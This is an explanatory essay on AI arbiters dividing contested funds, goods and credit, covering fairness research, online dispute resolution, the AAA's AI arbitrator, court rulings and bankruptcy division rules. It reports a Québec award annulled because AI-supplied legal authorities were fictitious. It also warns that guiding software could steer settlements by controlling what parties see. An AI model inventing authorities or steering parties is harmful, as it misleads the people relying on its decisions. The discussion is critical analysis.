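# Using AI to divide money, goods and credit among people with conflicting claims

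## Rival claims and what an AI arbiter decides

When several people claim the same money, goods, help or credit and there is not enough for all of them, someone has to decide who gets what. Judges, insolvency officials, housing officers and families settling an estate make these decisions. An AI arbiter is an AI system that proposes a division, drafts the decision for a person to sign, or makes the decision itself.

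For example, three former partners in a catering firm might disagree over how to divide the $120,000 left after the firm closed and paid its suppliers and bank. Ruth put in $90,000 when the firm opened, and Omar put in $30,000. Lena put in no cash, but she brought a delivery van worth $30,000 and worked half of the partners' total hours. Ruth wants her $90,000 back. Omar wants $50,000, which is his original $30,000 plus $20,000 that he says he lent the firm in its last winter. Lena wants $60,000, half of the money, because she did half of the work. Their claims total $200,000.

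Each partner is a claimant, a person or organisation that says it should receive part of what there is to divide. The $120,000 is the fund, the fixed amount available. A claim is what a claimant asks for, and a share is what the claimant receives. An entitlement is the amount that the governing law, contract or principle gives a claimant, and it can differ from the claim even when the claimant is honest. Suppose the partnership agreement requires the firm to repay partners' loans first and then divide the rest in proportion to the capital each partner contributed. If Omar's loan is real, he gets $20,000 for the loan and a quarter of the remaining $100,000. His entitlement is therefore $45,000, which is $5,000 less than he honestly claimed.

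### Facts, application and principle

The partners' quarrel sounds like one argument about money, but it contains three kinds of disagreement.

Ruth denies the loan. She says Omar was only putting back $20,000 he had taken out of the firm's account a few months earlier. This is a disagreement about facts, and bank records could settle it. If Omar did lend the money, the agreement gives Ruth $75,000, Omar $45,000 and Lena nothing. If he did not, Ruth gets $90,000 and Omar $30,000.

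The dispute over the van is about how to apply an agreed rule. Everyone accepts that Lena brought the van, that it was worth $30,000 and that capital determines the shares, but they disagree about whether a van counts as capital. More evidence about the van itself will not settle this. Someone has to interpret the word "capital", perhaps by looking at how the firm's accounts recorded the van or how courts have read similar clauses. If the van counts, and leaving the loan aside, total capital rises to $150,000, so Ruth gets $72,000 and Omar and Lena get $24,000 each.

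Lena mainly argues that the agreement should not govern at all. The partners signed a template and never looked at it again, and she thinks work built the firm. Her disagreement with Ruth is about principle, so they could agree on all the facts and on what the contract says and still differ by $60,000 over what Lena should get.

A person can check an AI arbiter's finding about the loan against the bank records. Its reading of "capital" is open to argument, but there are texts and precedents to argue from. The choice of principle has no comparable records or texts behind it, yet a system told only to divide the money fairly has to choose one, whether or not it says so. Existing law often settles this choice. A court would normally apply a valid agreement, and Lena would lose. The choice is much more open when there is no contract, or when an institution is writing its first rules.

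### Four principles, four divisions

Four principles recur. Under legal title, shares follow ownership, contract and statute. Under contribution, they depend on what each person put in or produced. Under need, the division favours whoever would be worst off without help, and under equality everyone gets the same. To apply these principles to the partners, we assume that Omar cannot prove the loan and that the van does not count as capital. We also assume that Omar has $50,000 in medical debts while the other two are comfortable, and that Ruth worked a sixth of the hours, Omar a third and Lena half.

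| Principle | How it works here | Ruth | Omar | Lena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal title | In proportion to capital, as the agreement requires | $90,000 | $30,000 | $0 |
| Contribution | In proportion to hours worked | $20,000 | $40,000 | $60,000 |
| Need | Omar's medical debts first, the rest split between the others | $35,000 | $50,000 | $35,000 |
| Equality | One third each | $40,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |

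Each partner prefers some other principle to equality, but equality is everyone's second choice (tied with contribution for Omar), which may be part of its appeal as a compromise. The principles are also open to interpretation. Contribution could mean cash, hours or results, and Ruth could fairly say that she contributed most. Anyone who appeals to need has to decide which needs count.

### Why honest people disagree

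People tend to favor the principle that pays them best, often without noticing. In an early experiment by David Messick and Keith Sentis, participants learned that someone who worked seven hours had received $25, and then named fair pay for someone who worked ten. Their average answer was $35.24 when they had worked the ten hours themselves and $30.29 when the other person had.

The economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein studied this self-serving bias with several colleagues in the 1990s, repeatedly using the same lawsuit, in which a motorcyclist sues a driver for $100,000 after a collision in Texas. Nobody else saw the impact, the driver had been drinking earlier in the day, and the motorcyclist may have been careless too. Stark and Milyavsky (2019) describe the 1993 version in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*. The researchers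 gave 80 undergraduates and 80 law students the same case file and randomly assigned each to be plaintiff or defendant. Each student guessed the judge's award and named a settlement that a neutral third party would consider fair. The plaintiffs' guesses averaged $14,527 more than the defendants', and their fair settlements averaged $17,709 more. The judge awarded $30,560, so the difference in fair settlements was more than half the award.

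The students who saw their own side most favourably may also have been stubborn negotiators, so Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and Camerer tested whether the role itself made settlement less likely. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), some people learned their role before reading the case file, and others learned it only after reading the file and writing down their judgements. Pairs who knew their roles from the start settled less often. Autor's lecture slides, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006), point out that the timing no longer seemed to matter after controlling for the difference in the two sides' perceptions, which suggests that the bias enters while people read. Hippel and Hoeppner repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (2019). The effect on settlement was in the same direction but much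 smaller, and their Bayesian analysis favoured there being no effect. The gap in judgements is therefore better supported than any estimate of how many settlements it prevents.

Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, tested a remedy. They gave the lawsuit to 49 pairs of MBA students and had about half of the pairs list the weaknesses of their own side before negotiating. In those pairs, the two sides' predictions of the award differed by $4,676 on average, against $21,783 in the other pairs, and 4 per cent failed to settle, against 35 per cent. In the team's earlier research, merely telling people about the bias had not worked. They expected it in their opponent but seemed to think themselves immune.

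Stark and Milyavsky gave an updated case file to 468 law students, who acted as lawyers for one side. Listing weaknesses made the students' predictions less biased, but their views of what was fair remained biased. A claimant who has listed weaknesses may well foresee an arbiter's decision and still think it unjust.

Nearly all of these people were students, and the sums were small; in the 1995 version, $10,000 in the case was worth $1 in cash. Higher stakes might not reduce the bias. Stark and Milyavsky cite an experiment in which offering €100 for accurate predictions of a court ruling did not reduce it. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) also reports biased judgements of fairness outside the laboratory, in negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania.

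The bias seems to need room for interpretation, and *Moral Property Rights in Bargaining with Infeasible Claims* (Gächter and Riedl, 2003) gave its 90 participants very little. They played department heads in a firm, in pairs. The one who did better on a quiz earned a claim of 1,660 points and the other a claim of 830, but the salary budget then shrank to 2,050. Before bargaining, each privately stated what a neutral arbitrator would consider fair. Winners said the winner should get 64.0 per cent of the budget and losers said 61.6 per cent, a gap that chance might explain. Both figures are close to the two thirds that a split in proportion to claims would give.

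Small differences still caused trouble. In 23 of the 45 pairs the two views of a fair division added up to more than the budget. Those pairs took 737 seconds on average to reach an agreement, compared with 435 seconds for pairs in which the loser would have given the winner more than the winner thought fair. (Gächter and Riedl use "entitlement" for what people feel they deserve, which is not the same as what a contract or principle gives them.)

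Bias is only part of the explanation, because people also hold different ideals. In *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals* (2007), Cappelen, Hole and colleagues tried to separate what people think is fair from what they are willing to give up. They gave 96 students at the Norwegian School of Economics 300 kroner each, about $50. Each student chose how much to invest, up to 200 kroner in each of two games, and chance determined whether that student's investments doubled or quadrupled. Each then proposed how to divide the combined proceeds with a partner.

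Write *q*₁ and *q*₂ for the two players' investments, *a*₁ and *a*₂ for their rates of return, and *X* = *a*₁*q*₁ + *a*₂*q*₂ for the total. Cappelen and colleagues compared three views of what player 1 should get:

- Strict egalitarians split everything equally: *X*/2.
- Libertarians give each player what that player produced: *a*₁*q*₁.
- Liberal egalitarians hold people responsible for their choices but not their luck, so they divide in proportion to investment: *X* · *q*₁/(*q*₁ + *q*₂).

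If player 1 invests 200 kroner and quadruples it while player 2 invests 100 and doubles it, the total is 1,000 kroner. Player 1's fair share is 500 for a strict egalitarian, 800 for a libertarian and about 667 for a liberal egalitarian.

The researchers estimated that 43.5 per cent of the students were strict egalitarians, 38.1 per cent liberal egalitarians and 18.4 per cent libertarians. They had to infer these shares from the pattern of offers, because most students offered less than any of the three ideals required, and the standard errors are between seven and nine percentage points. They also checked whether students switched to whichever ideal gave them the most money. In games where the ideals diverged, a student who did this could have justified taking 59.3 per cent on average instead of half. The students asked for 73 per cent in those games and 71 per cent in games where all three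 ideals meant an equal split, a difference that could easily be chance. There was therefore little sign that students chose ideals to serve themselves, unlike in the lawsuit, probably because they had a few clear numbers to consider while the litigants had 27 pages of conflicting testimony.

People with nothing to gain also disagree about what is fair. *Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 65,000 people in 60 countries. In the set-up described in Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?*, two people did a job, one received six dollars and the other nothing, and a third person decided whether to redistribute the money. Views differed significantly between countries, mainly over whether inequality that comes from luck is fair. The meritocratic view, which accepts inequality that people have earned, was most common in the West,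 but in many countries a substantial number of people either preferred equality or accepted the inequality, whatever its cause.

A neutral arbiter, whether human or machine, has no stake in the $120,000 and so avoids the bias that Ruth and Lena bring to their own claims. But the arbiter still has to decide whether Lena's hours should outweigh Ruth's capital, and impartial people disagree about that.

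### Bringing in a third party

In mediation, a neutral person helps the claimants reach their own agreement but cannot impose one. In arbitration, the claimants agree to let a neutral person decide for them. Courts will usually enforce the arbitrator's written decision, called an award. Online dispute resolution means settling disputes through software, with or without a human decision-maker. A language model, which is an AI system trained on text, can read the claimants' submissions and write a reasoned decision. It could suggest a figure to Ruth, Omar and Lena's mediator or replace their arbitrator, so the partners would also need to agree on how much of the decision to hand over.

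They would also need a division rule, a formula or procedure that turns claims, contributions or preferences into shares. Which rules make sense depends partly on whether the claims can all be valid. Abraham and Avraham-Re'em (2026), in *Allocation Under Unknown Overlaps*, stress the difference between debts and claims of ownership. A bankrupt firm may really owe all of its creditors but not have enough money to pay them. If Ruth and Lena each say that they own the whole van, at least one of them is wrong. A rule designed for unpaid debts may not suit cases of contested ownership like this one.

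The choice also depends on what there is to divide:

| What there is to divide | Example | Kind of method |
|---|---|---|
| A sum too small for all the claims | The partners' $120,000 | A rule that turns claims into shares |
| Credit or revenue from joint work | Income from a pass to several museums; editing credit for a film | A rule based on what each participant added |
| Goods that people value differently | A house, a piano and a set of letters left to three heirs | A procedure that starts from each person's own valuations |
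| Help rationed by need | Social housing; donor organs | A priority score, a number that ranks the applicants |

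## How much of the decision to hand over

Ruth, Omar and Lena could use software for a small part of their dispute or all of it. Most systems fall into one of four degrees of delegation, which differ in who decides and who has to explain the result and correct it if it is wrong.

| Degree of delegation | Who decides | Who answers for the result |
|---|---|---|
| Software guides the parties to a settlement | The parties | The parties, for what they accept; the operator, for the options it shows them |
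| Software computes a rule that the parties chose | The parties, by choosing the rule and agreeing on the inputs | The parties, for the rule and the inputs; the supplier, for the calculation |
| A model drafts and a person signs | The person, at least formally | The person who signs |
| A model decides alone | The model | Unclear; perhaps the company that runs it |

### Software that guides the parties to a settlement

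The best-known example is the system eBay built for disputes between buyers and sellers. A buyer whose item never arrived or did not match its description picks the problem from a list and says what remedy they want. The software passes this to the seller, offers both sides standard solutions, such as a partial refund, and relays their messages. eBay's staff step in only if the two cannot agree.

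Colin Rule, who ran online dispute resolution at eBay and its payments company PayPal until 2011, has said that the system handled about 60 million disputes a year and that software settled about 90 per cent of them without staff. People still quote these figures, but they are well over a decade old and come from the system's own designers. They also show only that the disputes ended, and some may have ended because the buyer gave up on a small refund.

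Rule's *Quantifying the Economic Benefits of Effective Redress* (2012) is more useful because it compares how active buyers were on eBay before and after a dispute. Buyers who had been through the process generally became more active, even those who lost, but buyers whose cases took more than about six weeks became less active. Delay apparently put buyers off more than losing did. However, buyers chose whether to file a complaint, and those who did may already have meant to keep using the site. Continued shopping was also what eBay wanted from the process, and it is weak evidence that the outcomes were fair.

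Much of eBay's success came from its circumstances. The sums were mostly small, the same few complaints came up millions of times, a tracking number could often show whether a parcel had arrived, and the company had some control over the payment. The partners have none of these advantages. Nobody has seen their exact dispute before, and there is no standard way to decide whether a van counts as capital.

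British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a public institution that opened in 2016, uses software to guide people through disputes. Its work includes claims of up to CAD 5,000 and disputes between owners of flats in the same building. People can start with the Solution Explorer, a free online questionnaire that narrows down the problem, explains the law in plain language and offers template letters to send to the other side. The questionnaire follows paths that human experts wrote in advance. If the letters do not work, the claimant applies to the tribunal, and the parties can try to negotiate. A human case manager then helps them look for an agreement. If they find none, a tribunal member considers the evidence and gives a written decision, which the winner can enforce like a court order and the loser can ask a court to review.

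The tribunal automates the early stages of a dispute and leaves the final stage to people. It accepts higher costs than eBay did so that a named official gives reasons in every case the parties cannot settle.

A great advantage of guiding software is that people can reject its suggestions, but this protects them less than it seems to. People settle based on what they know, and the operator controls much of what they see. If a program opened Lena's negotiation by showing her the agreement's figure of zero, she might gladly take $5,000 without learning that the van could be worth $24,000 to her. An operator with a stake in the outcome, such as a marketplace that wants to keep its best sellers, could steer thousands of settlements this way without deciding any of them.

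### Software that computes a rule the parties chose

Suppose the partners accept that their agreement governs, and disagree only about the loan and the van. Software can then work out every possible result before anyone has decided anything:

| Is the loan real? | Does the van count as capital? | Ruth | Omar | Lena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | $90,000 | $30,000 | $0 |
| Yes | No | $75,000 | $45,000 | $0 |
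| No | Yes | $72,000 | $24,000 | $24,000 |
| Yes | Yes | $60,000 | $40,000 | $20,000 |

In the last row, Omar first gets back his $20,000. The remaining $100,000 is then divided in proportion to capital of $90,000, $30,000 and $30,000, which gives Ruth $60,000 and the other two $20,000 each.

With this simple calculation, the partners can see how much money depends on each question. The loan question is worth $15,000 or $16,000 to Omar, depending on whether the van counts. The loan costs Lena $4,000 if the van counts and nothing otherwise. The partners might decide to pay a human arbitrator to answer the two yes-or-no questions, then take the division from the table.

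They could also let software split the difference. In blind bidding, each side secretly enters a limit, and the program announces a settlement only if the limits overlap. Say the van does not count, so Omar should get either $30,000 or $45,000. Ruth enters $38,000 as the most she would let him have, and Omar enters $36,000 as the least he would take. The program settles on the midpoint, $37,000, and Ruth keeps $83,000. If Omar had entered $40,000, the program would have reported only that there was no deal, and neither would have learned the other's limit. Omar has a reason to enter more than his true minimum, since an entry of $38,000 would have brought him another $1,000. But every increase raises the risk of no deal.

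The strength of delegating only the calculation is that anyone can repeat it, though in practice people often don't. Divorcing couples in England and Wales set out their finances on a court document called Form E, and in January 2016 the Ministry of Justice disclosed that the calculator in its online version had been leaving debts out of the total. Staff found the faulty form in 3,638 case files, 2,235 of which had already closed. Anyone with a pocket calculator could have checked the totals, but the couples, their lawyers and the courts had mostly trusted the form.

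The parties also cannot use a formula to determine whether Omar lent the money. Someone has to supply the inputs, and when the parties dispute the inputs, they need a person or a system that can read evidence.

### A model that drafts and a person who signs

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a not-for-profit body founded in 1926, is one of the main providers of arbitration in the United States. On 3 November 2025, it opened its AI arbitrator for construction disputes between two parties who agree to have the case decided on documents alone, according to its *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). The AAA developed it with QuantumBlack, the AI arm of the consultancy McKinsey. Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* (2026) reports that the developers trained it on more than 1,500 construction awards, then refined it with expert-labelled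 examples and feedback from arbitrators and construction lawyers.

The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) and its web page on the system, the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, together describe how a case runs:

1. The claimant files a short account of the dispute online, names the sum it wants and pays $2,500, which covers both the AAA's fees and the human arbitrator's pay. The other side has 10 business days to agree to the process. If it refuses, the AAA refunds the fee, and a case that the contract sends to the AAA goes to ordinary arbitration.
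2. The claimant submits its arguments, evidence and legal authorities, the respondent answers, and the claimant may reply. Each has 10 business days. The model and the human arbitrator may consider only what is in these submissions.
3. The model summarises the claims, exhibits and law, and each side checks the summaries. It then produces an account of the whole case with a timeline and the key issues, and the parties can comment on that too.
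4. The model selects a human arbitrator from the AAA's roster. The arbitrator must disclose any conflict of interest, and if a party objects on grounds such as bias, the AAA removes the arbitrator and the model selects another.
5. The model summarises the key issues for the arbitrator, who can edit the summaries. It then analyses each issue, and the arbitrator can give it feedback on the analysis.
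6. The model drafts an award with brief reasons. The arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of it, and then signs. The award is due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments.
7. For 10 business days afterwards, a party can ask the arbitrator to correct clerical or calculation errors. The arbitrator cannot reopen the decision itself.

The parties never see the model's analysis of the issues or its draft award. They can correct a summary that misstates their argument, but if the summary is accurate and the analysis gives a bad reason for rejecting the argument, only the arbitrator can notice before the award becomes final.

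The AAA says on its web page that the tool does not make case decisions, but under its rules the parties consent to have the tool "make a preliminary decision", which the arbitrator then reviews and finalises. The rules are closer to what happens in steps 5 and 6, although the arbitrator can intervene before there is a draft.

The value of that intervention depends on the arbitrator's time and independence. Gorer (2026), in *AI Arbitration*, raises the problem of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when it is wrong, and warns that arbitrators could become reviewers who justify a result after the fact. The $2,500 fee adds to this worry. An arbitrator who charged $400 an hour would use it up in just over six hours, even if the AAA kept nothing. Reading a full construction file and reasoning through it afresh could easily take longer. The best evidence would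 be how often arbitrators change the outcome of a draft, and how often they catch errors planted in it as a test.

The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* makes the human arbitrator responsible for finding and correcting errors. But the rules bar the parties from suing the arbitrator or the AAA, and from calling either to testify. Arbitrators commonly have this kind of protection, so using AI has not made matters worse, but it means the arbitrator risks little beyond their reputation if the award is wrong. A party who thinks it is wrong has to persuade a court to set it aside, on narrow grounds.

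### The claimed savings and the missing awards

The AAA claims that the system resolves cases 20 to 25 per cent faster and costs 35 to 45 per cent less. According to Akin Gump, the AAA also projects that a case which usually takes 60 to 75 days will take about 30 to 45. That would cut the time by 40 to 50 per cent, roughly twice the improvement in speed it claims.

The projection of 30 to 45 days is also hard to reconcile with the AAA's own deadlines. If both sides use all the time they have, the response, the two main submissions and the reply take 40 business days, and the award can take another five. That is nine weeks, not counting time for the parties to comment on the summaries or for a counterclaim. A case can finish within the projected time only if the parties file early, which an AI model can't make them do.

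A bigger problem with the evidence is that the savings cannot have come from completed live cases, at least up to March 2026. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the system had not issued its first award by then. The AAA was already giving the 20 to 25 per cent figure in October 2025, before the launch, and attributed it to early testing, but it has not explained publicly how it measured savings in those tests.

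No public report of a first award seems to have followed. The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the AAA AI Arbitrator*, from June 2026, describes the process at length but mentions no award issued so far. Because the AAA keeps its cases confidential, the AI arbitrator could have issued an award without a public announcement.

Quinn Emanuel attributed the slow start partly to the need for both sides to agree. Consent is harder to get once a dispute has begun, because a respondent who expects to lose has little reason to want a faster decision. Companies could agree in advance in their contracts, but disputes under those contracts take time to arise. The AAA has built a second product on the same technology. Its Resolution Simulator, which the American Arbitration Association (2026) announced in March, gives one party a simulated decision based on that party's submissions alone.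 This could help people drop weak claims early, but it could also let a well-prepared party test arguments on much the same system that will later draft the award.

The three catering partners could not use the AI arbitrator even if they all wanted to, because its rules cover only construction disputes between two parties.

### When a court will undo the result

A court can annul an award even if an arbitrator has signed it. In April 2026 the Superior Court of Québec annulled one because the arbitrator had relied on authorities that did not exist. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* describes this as apparently the first time a state court has set aside an AI-drafted award.

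The dispute began when Centre de Santé Osman, which provided accommodation for adults, sought retroactive payments for care from the public health authority, Santé Québec. The authority refused in 2021. Nearly three years later ARIHQ, the association that represents such providers, gave formal notice of a claim for about CAD 1,225,000. The governing agreement allowed only 90 days to give notice. ARIHQ argued that the deadline was unlawfully short, but the arbitrator upheld it and dismissed the claim.

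The court reasoned that because the parties have a right to choose their arbitrator, they can expect that person to decide the case and give the reasons. The arbitrator therefore may not delegate the core of the job to anyone else. The court found that the case law and commentary central to the award's reasoning were fictitious, and that by relying on them without checking, the arbitrator had in effect handed over the decision. It ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days.

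The ruling does not ban arbitrators from using AI. The court asked whether the breach of procedure was serious enough to undermine the integrity of the process, and accepted that some awards would stand despite AI assistance or mistaken citations. Wolters Kluwer points out that the result might have been different if the arbitrator had verified the authorities, or if those authorities had mattered less to the reasoning. The ruling also did not award ARIHQ the money it claimed, and a new arbitrator could read the same 90-day clause, cite real cases and dismiss the claim again.

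The invented authorities revealed the delegation. An arbitrator who signs a model's draft without reading it is just as guilty of delegating the decision when every citation is correct, but the losing party then has almost no way to prove it. As models invent fewer authorities, courts will lose their most visible evidence of delegation and may have to ask for records of what the arbitrator read and changed.

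In the first American case on an arbitrator's alleged use of AI, James LaPaglia asked a federal court in California to throw out an arbitration award. LaPaglia, who used the game platform Steam as a consumer and small developer, had lost an arbitration against its owner, Valve, over alleged anticompetitive practices. According to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026), his petition accused the AAA arbitrator of combining claims without consent and of using ChatGPT to decide the dispute. Reynolds, in *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award*, called the case the first direct judicial test of whether AI drafting can invalidate an award. In December 2025 the court dismissed the petition for lack of jurisdiction, because it raised no question of federal law and the sum in dispute fell short of the $75,000 that would otherwise have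 let the court hear it. The judge never ruled on whether the arbitrator had used ChatGPT or whether it would have mattered.

An American court might well be more forgiving than the one in Québec. The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 lets courts overturn an award only on limited grounds, such as misconduct, bias or an arbitrator exceeding the powers the parties gave them. Judges generally cannot examine the arbitrator's reasoning. David Horton, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bloomberg Government that an invented citation alone would probably not be enough to overturn an award.

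The AAA's rules deal with part of this risk by having both sides consent to the model's role from the start. An arbitrator who revises the AAA's draft is therefore doing what the parties agreed to, unlike one who secretly uses ChatGPT. The parties also agreed to a review, so their consent does not cover an arbitrator who signs the draft without reading it.

### A model that decides alone

The strongest practical argument for removing the human is cost. A $2,500 fee makes no sense in a dispute over $2,000, and many people with small claims now get no decision. A model could read their documents and explain its decision at any hour, for very little money.

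Some companies have tried to sell arbitration done entirely by AI. LawNext's *Legal Tech Startup to Launch AI-Powered Arbitration Service Promising Reduced Costs* (2025) reported on Arbitrus.ai, which its founders presented as the first end-to-end AI arbitration system, at a tenth of the usual price. They said that in the company's own tests on 100 hypothetical disputes, it made nothing up and missed no issues. Such tests are weak evidence of how the system would handle a claimant who hides documents or a contract with a missing page.

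It is uncertain whether courts would enforce an award that no human has signed. Amy Schmitz, a law professor at Ohio State University, told Bloomberg Government that enforcement of such an award under the Federal Arbitration Act is questionable. But the act also requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements according to their terms, and two companies might have agreed to an award without human sign-off. To enforce an award in another country, the winner usually relies on the New York Convention, a treaty under which countries enforce each other's arbitral awards. Akin Gump note that it covers awards "made by arbitrators" and lets a court refuse one that violates local public policy. They see some risk even for the AAA's signed awards, and the risk would be much greater for an unsigned one. French law is stricter. Sinnott, of the law firm Gowling WLG, points to Article 1450 of the Code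 of Civil Procedure, which requires a human arbitrator.

In January 2026 the California Senate passed a bill that would bar arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI, and sent it to the state Assembly. Horton thinks a complete ban on AI in arbitration could conflict with the Federal Arbitration Act. The European Union's AI Act classifies systems that help apply the law to facts in alternative dispute resolution as high-risk and requires human oversight of them.

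Enforcement matters less when someone neutral already holds the money. The partners could put their $120,000 in an escrow account and instruct the agent to pay it out as the model decides. Nobody would then need to go to court to collect. A partner who felt cheated could still sue, but that partner would have to start the case, and the money would already have been paid out.

The parties would also have to specify which model they meant. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* describes an experiment in which two successive versions of Anthropic's Claude reached different decisions in 11 of 99 disputes. A contract that names only "an AI arbitrator" lets whoever runs the service choose the model. If the decision is bad, the operator's terms may exclude liability, and the parties may have no arbitrator to complain about.

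### What people choose and how they feel afterwards

The case for using AI in these decisions is weaker if people do not want a machine to decide. Marina Chugunova and Wolfgang Luhan tested whether people do in *Ruled by Robots* (2024), an online experiment with more than 200 participants. People earned money by completing tasks, and a third party then redistributed the earnings between two of them. Before the redistribution, participants chose whether the third party should be a human or an algorithm.

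About 63 per cent chose the algorithm. Chugunova and Luhan found that concern about human bias did not drive the choice.

After seeing the decisions, participants rated those made by humans more favourably, even though most had preferred the algorithm beforehand. Their ratings depended mainly on how much money they received and on whether the division fitted their own ideal of fairness. They tolerated a division that departed from that ideal if another recognisable ideal could explain it, but reacted badly to divisions that fitted none.

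This was a small experiment with modest sums, and redistributing pay for simple tasks is very different from judging whether a loan was real. Still, the experiment casts doubt on a common defence of AI arbiters, that people agreed to use them. Someone can willingly choose an algorithm and later resent its decisions. The findings also suggest that an arbiter should tell people which principle it applied. Lena may never agree that capital should determine the split, but she would probably find it easier to accept $0 under a rule she recognises than $11,300 under one she doesn't.

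### The argument over AI judges

The legal scholar Eugene Volokh made the best-known case for AI judges in *Chief Justice Robots* (2019). He proposes testing a machine the way we might test a person for the same job. The software and human judges would write opinions in the same cases, and expert evaluators would compare them without knowing who wrote which. Volokh argues that if the software's opinions are at least as persuasive as those of ordinary human judges, and its operators can protect it against hacking, we should in principle accept it as a judge.

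Volokh argues that it does not matter whether the software understands law or has anything like human judgement, because we cannot look inside a human judge's head either, and we assess judges largely by their written reasons. He also expects the change to be gradual, with software first drafting opinions for human judges to check. This was a thought experiment when the essay appeared, but the AAA's system now works in much the same way, though for private disputes.

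Volokh's argument depends on judging opinions by their persuasiveness, and persuasive opinions can be wrong. A fictitious precedent that fits the case perfectly makes an opinion more convincing until someone looks it up. Volokh could answer that competent evaluators would look it up, and that human judges also write persuasive opinions for bad decisions. That answer works for errors an expert can find in the text, but less well when the opinion leaves out something important, such as a bank statement that would have proved Omar's loan.

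In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (2023), the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas argues that the debate has focused on whether AI would reach legally correct decisions and has neglected the value of the process. Three features of that process could be lost even if every decision were correct. The first is explainability. The losing party should get the reasons that justify the decision, but a model can produce a fluent justification that had little to do with how it reached the result. The second is answerability, which means that someone takes responsibility for the decision and can be called on to defend it. The third is reciprocity, the relationship between people who live under the same law and could each come before a court. A machine judge does not share that relationship with the people it judges, because it will never be in their position.

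Tasioulas does not rule out replacing a judge with AI. These costs have to be weighed against the benefits, and they vary with the setting. Two building firms arguing over an invoice may care much less about reciprocity than about getting paid before the end of the quarter. A family refused social housing has no comparable choice about where their case is decided, and has more reason to want an official who must face them.

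AI should also be compared with human decision-makers as they are. Under the AAA's rules, the human arbitrator gives brief reasons, cannot reopen the decision and cannot be sued or made to testify. Anyone who objects that a machine would not be answerable has to explain how answerable the arbitrator is now. Judges in public courts are considerably more answerable, because hearings are open and parties can appeal, so Tasioulas's argument is stronger there.

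Neither position settles what to do when the parties disagree about principle. Volokh's evaluators would judge whether an opinion on Lena's hours and Ruth's capital was persuasive, and those with different ideals of fairness would prefer different opinions. Requiring a human signature doesn't resolve the disagreement either, because it only replaces the model's choice of principle with the arbitrator's. The partners can avoid the problem by agreeing on the principle first and delegating only its application. An institution that serves thousands of strangers cannot ask each of them to agree, so people with the authority to make rules have to choose the principle openly before any software applies it.

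## Dividing a sum that cannot meet every claim

Suppose a bakery closes with $200,000 left. It owes its miller $100,000, its landlord $200,000 and its bank $300,000, and no one disputes these debts. Economists call this a claims problem. The claims add up to more than the fund, and someone has to decide how to divide the shortfall. Barry O'Neill set out the mathematical version in *A problem of rights arbitration from the Talmud* (1982).

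*E* is the fund, *c*ᵢ is the amount claimant *i* claims and *C* is the total of the claims. A division rule must produce shares that add up to *E*, with no share negative or larger than the corresponding claim. Many divisions meet these conditions, and the bank could receive anything from nothing to the whole $200,000.

The rules in this section are meant for claims that are no longer in doubt, and the catering partners are still arguing about whether Lena's is valid. Their claims come to $200,000 and the fund is $120,000, so they could pay everyone 60 per cent of what they ask, which gives Ruth $54,000, Omar $30,000 and Lena $36,000. But that would treat Lena's claim as no less valid than Ruth's. Under the partnership agreement, the three entitlements add up to exactly $120,000 however the questions about the loan and the van are answered, so the fund can cover all of them in full.

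### Five rules and one example

In the formulas below, λ stands for whatever number makes the shares add up to the fund.

| Rule | What claimant *i* receives |
|---|---|
| Proportional | *E* · *c*ᵢ / *C* |
| Constrained equal awards | min(*c*ᵢ, λ) |
| Constrained equal losses | max(0, *c*ᵢ − λ) |
| Contested garment (two claimants, *i* and *j*) | (*E* + min(*c*ᵢ, *E*) − min(*c*ⱼ, *E*)) / 2 |
| Talmud | min(*c*ᵢ/2, λ) if *E* is at most *C*/2; otherwise max(*c*ᵢ/2, *c*ᵢ − λ) |

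Four of these rules apply to the bakery. The proportional rule pays each creditor a third of what they are owed, because the $200,000 available is a third of the $600,000 total debt. Equal awards gives each creditor the same amount unless that would exceed someone's claim. No claim is that small here, so each gets $66,667.

The equal-losses rule divides the $400,000 shortfall equally among the three creditors. An equal share would be $133,333, but the bakery owes the miller only $100,000. The miller therefore loses the full $100,000, and the landlord and the bank split the remaining $300,000, losing $150,000 each.

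The Talmud rule depends on whether the fund covers half of the total claims. Here the fund does not, so the creditors share equally, but nobody can receive more than half of their claim. The miller reaches that limit at $50,000, and the other two split the remaining $150,000.

| Rule | Miller (owed $100,000) | Landlord (owed $200,000) | Bank (owed $300,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | $33,333 | $66,667 | $100,000 |
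| Equal awards | $66,667 | $66,667 | $66,667 |
| Equal losses | $0 | $50,000 | $150,000 |
| Talmud | $50,000 | $75,000 | $75,000 |

*Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne, 2026) reports that the proportional rule is the one people use most in practice. The usual argument for it is that every dollar of debt deserves the same treatment, whoever holds it. That makes sense for debts that people buy and sell. If the bank sold its debt in equal parts to three investors, they would together receive the same $100,000 under the proportional rule. Under equal awards, five creditors would get $40,000 each, so the investors would collect $120,000 on a debt for which the bank would have received $66,667.

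The equal awards rule favours small claimants. Its supporters give equal weight to each person rather than to each dollar claimed, and their case is particularly good when the fund is tiny. Aumann (2002), in *Game Theory in the Talmud*, points out that if the fund is no larger than the smallest debt, the part of any debt beyond the fund might well be irrelevant, since nobody can get more than there is. The objection is that the rule can largely ignore real differences in what people are owed. The bank, for example, gets the same as the miller despite having lent three times as much.

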